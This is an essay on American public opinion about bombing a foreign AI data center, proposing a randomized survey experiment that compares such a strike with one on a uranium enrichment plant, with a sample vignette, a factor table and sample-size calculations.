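Americans have heard for decades that Iran must not get the bomb. In July 2026, 82 percent were very or somewhat concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons and 85 percent about North Korea, according to YouGov (2026). A president who wanted to bomb a data center would first have to explain why it was dangerous, and some experts would immediately dispute the explanation. Opinion could change quickly if a Chinese AI did something frightening or if leaders of both parties agreed on the danger. AI might then come to seem worse than a bomb, since some of its critics think it could kill everyone.

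Public support for a data center depends on what people think it is for. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* reports a poll in which people who intended to vote Democratic supported data centers for online banking by 41 to 27 percent but opposed those for training AI by 41 to 29. Republican support was also lower for AI training than for online banking, at 46 percent compared with 54. A government planning a strike would therefore call its target an AI training site, while the other side would talk about the hospitals and shops that depended on it, and both descriptions would be true of a site used for both purposes.

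Private ownership could make a strike on a data center look like an attack on a business, particularly if foreign customers keep their data there. But officials increasingly treat data centers as military assets. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American air force general, wrote that data "is a strategic asset" in defense of building data centers in the United States. China could quote him to justify attacking one.

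An attack on a data center could kill few people, because data centers employ few people for their size and an attacker who wanted only to destroy the chips could bomb at night or even give a warning. The low death toll would probably increase support only a little, since the number of foreign deaths barely changed overall support in the North Korean experiment.

Retaliation is likely to matter most, but many Americans may not think of it. In the YouGov poll, only 67 percent identified China as a country with nuclear weapons. A pollster who asked about bombing a Chinese data center without mentioning China's arsenal would probably overestimate support, which would shrink once opponents of the strike brought up the arsenal.

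Four of these five differences point toward less support for a strike on the data center. But the difference in retaliation risk comes from the country, not the type of facility. Bombing an Iranian data center would bring no nuclear retaliation, and bombing a new Chinese enrichment plant would be as risky as bombing a Chinese data center. A survey would have to place both facilities in the same country to test whether the type of facility affects support.

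### A survey that would test it

Each respondent would read a short text about a facility in an unnamed country, with some of the wording randomized. One complete version could read as follows.

> A country that is not an ally of the United States is building a large data center, a site that houses thousands of computers. It will use the site to create an artificial intelligence (AI) more powerful than any that exists today. American intelligence agencies think there is a one in five chance that the country will use this AI to attack the United States within five years. The country has never attacked the United States or its allies, but it has refused all requests to stop the project. Its government owns the site, which has no other use. It has no missiles that can reach American cities. American aircraft could bomb the site now. The strike would have a 70 percent chance of stopping the project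 for at least two years, and would probably kill about 50 people. The president favors the strike, and leaders of the other party oppose it.

Respondents would then answer this question: "Should the United States bomb the site now, or should it not?" They could choose "definitely should", "probably should", "probably should not", "definitely should not" or "not sure".

The table lists the six details that the computer would vary.

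| Factor | Wording above | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | A data center to create a more powerful AI | A uranium enrichment plant to make the country's first nuclear weapon |
| Civilian use | None | Millions of civilians also depend on the site every day |
| Owner | The government | A private company |
| Deaths | About 50 | About 5,000 |
| Retaliation | No missiles that can reach American cities | Missiles that could kill thousands of people in American cities |
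| Party leaders | The two parties disagree | Leaders of both parties favor the strike |

The enrichment plant is the control. The rest of the text stays the same, including the one in five chance of an attack, so a gap in support between the two facilities would show how much the word "AI" changes people's willingness to bomb. The missiles in the fifth row carry no nuclear warheads because a country that already had nuclear warheads could not be building its first.

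The control also helps check the sample and question wording against earlier surveys. About 53 percent of Americans favored the strike on a nondemocracy in the experiment by Tomz and Weeks, and 60 percent approved of the 2025 raid on Iran when Reagan Foundation (2025) described it as a "targeted airstrike". If only a quarter of the control group would bomb the enrichment plant, the researchers would know that their text or respondents differed from earlier ones, and would not attribute low support in the other group to AI.

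The number of people the survey needs in each group depends on the smallest difference in support it should be able to detect. When support is near 50 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d requires about 3.92 / d² per group. That is about 400 people per group for a difference of 10 points and about 1,600 for a difference of 5 points.

Because the computer chooses each detail independently, all six comparisons can use the same people. Of 800 respondents, about 400 read about a data center and 400 about an enrichment plant, and each of the other details also splits the 800 in half. Thus 800 people are enough to detect a 10-point effect of any detail, and 3,200 are enough to detect a 5-point effect. Testing whether retaliation matters 10 points more for a data center than for an enrichment plant would also take about 3,200 people, because it means comparing two differences.

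The larger sample is worth the money because a finding of no difference would be as important as a large one. With 1,600 people per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 points. If the measured gap were zero, the researchers could say with some confidence that the research on nuclear programs applies to data centers when people think the danger is the same. With 400 per group, the margin is about 7 points, which is too wide to support that conclusion. The researchers should register the type of facility in advance as their main comparison, because with six comparisons there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one looks significant by luck alone.

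Respondents may not believe what the survey tells them. Someone who thinks AI is a fad will not accept a one in five chance of an attack, and someone who greatly fears AI may assume the chance is higher. After answering the main question, respondents should therefore estimate the chances of an attack, of the strike working and of retaliation, and say which country they had in mind. If support differs between the two facilities only because people doubt the danger from AI, evidence of a real danger could close the gap.

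A separate group of the same size should read that the president has already ordered the strike and say whether they approve. Comparing the groups would show how much support a leader gains by acting first, without asking the same people twice. The invented scenario still wouldn't show how many Americans would back a strike on China. Measuring that would take an ordinary, nationally representative poll of about 1,000 people that names China, mentions its nuclear weapons and offers negotiation, sanctions and cyberattack as alternatives to bombing.

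Outside the United States, the survey text would name the respondent's own country as the possible attacker. Britain would be useful because the results could be compared with earlier work, Israel because its public backed a preventive attack, and the United Arab Emirates because its data centers have been bombed. Samples as large as those in *Beyond Killer Robots*, which averaged about 1,000 people per country, could detect effects of roughly 9 points in each country. Researchers in China would have to use "Country A" and "Country B", as in the experiment on UN approval.

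Officials are the hardest group to recruit. With 100 legislators, the fewest that would be useful, only effects of at least about 28 points would be easy to detect if each legislator read one version. Each could instead judge six versions in a row. Having the same person read about both facilities would largely cancel out differences in how willing people are to bomb. But legislators may notice what is changing and try to answer consistently.

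To learn whether public opinion makes a threat to strike a data center more believable, the researchers could also show officials in other countries an invented poll. Half would read that 70 percent of Americans support the strike and half that 30 percent do, and all would estimate the chance that the president will order it. Chinese officials would be the most informative group, but they are very unlikely to take part, so retired diplomats and scholars who advise the government would have to stand in.
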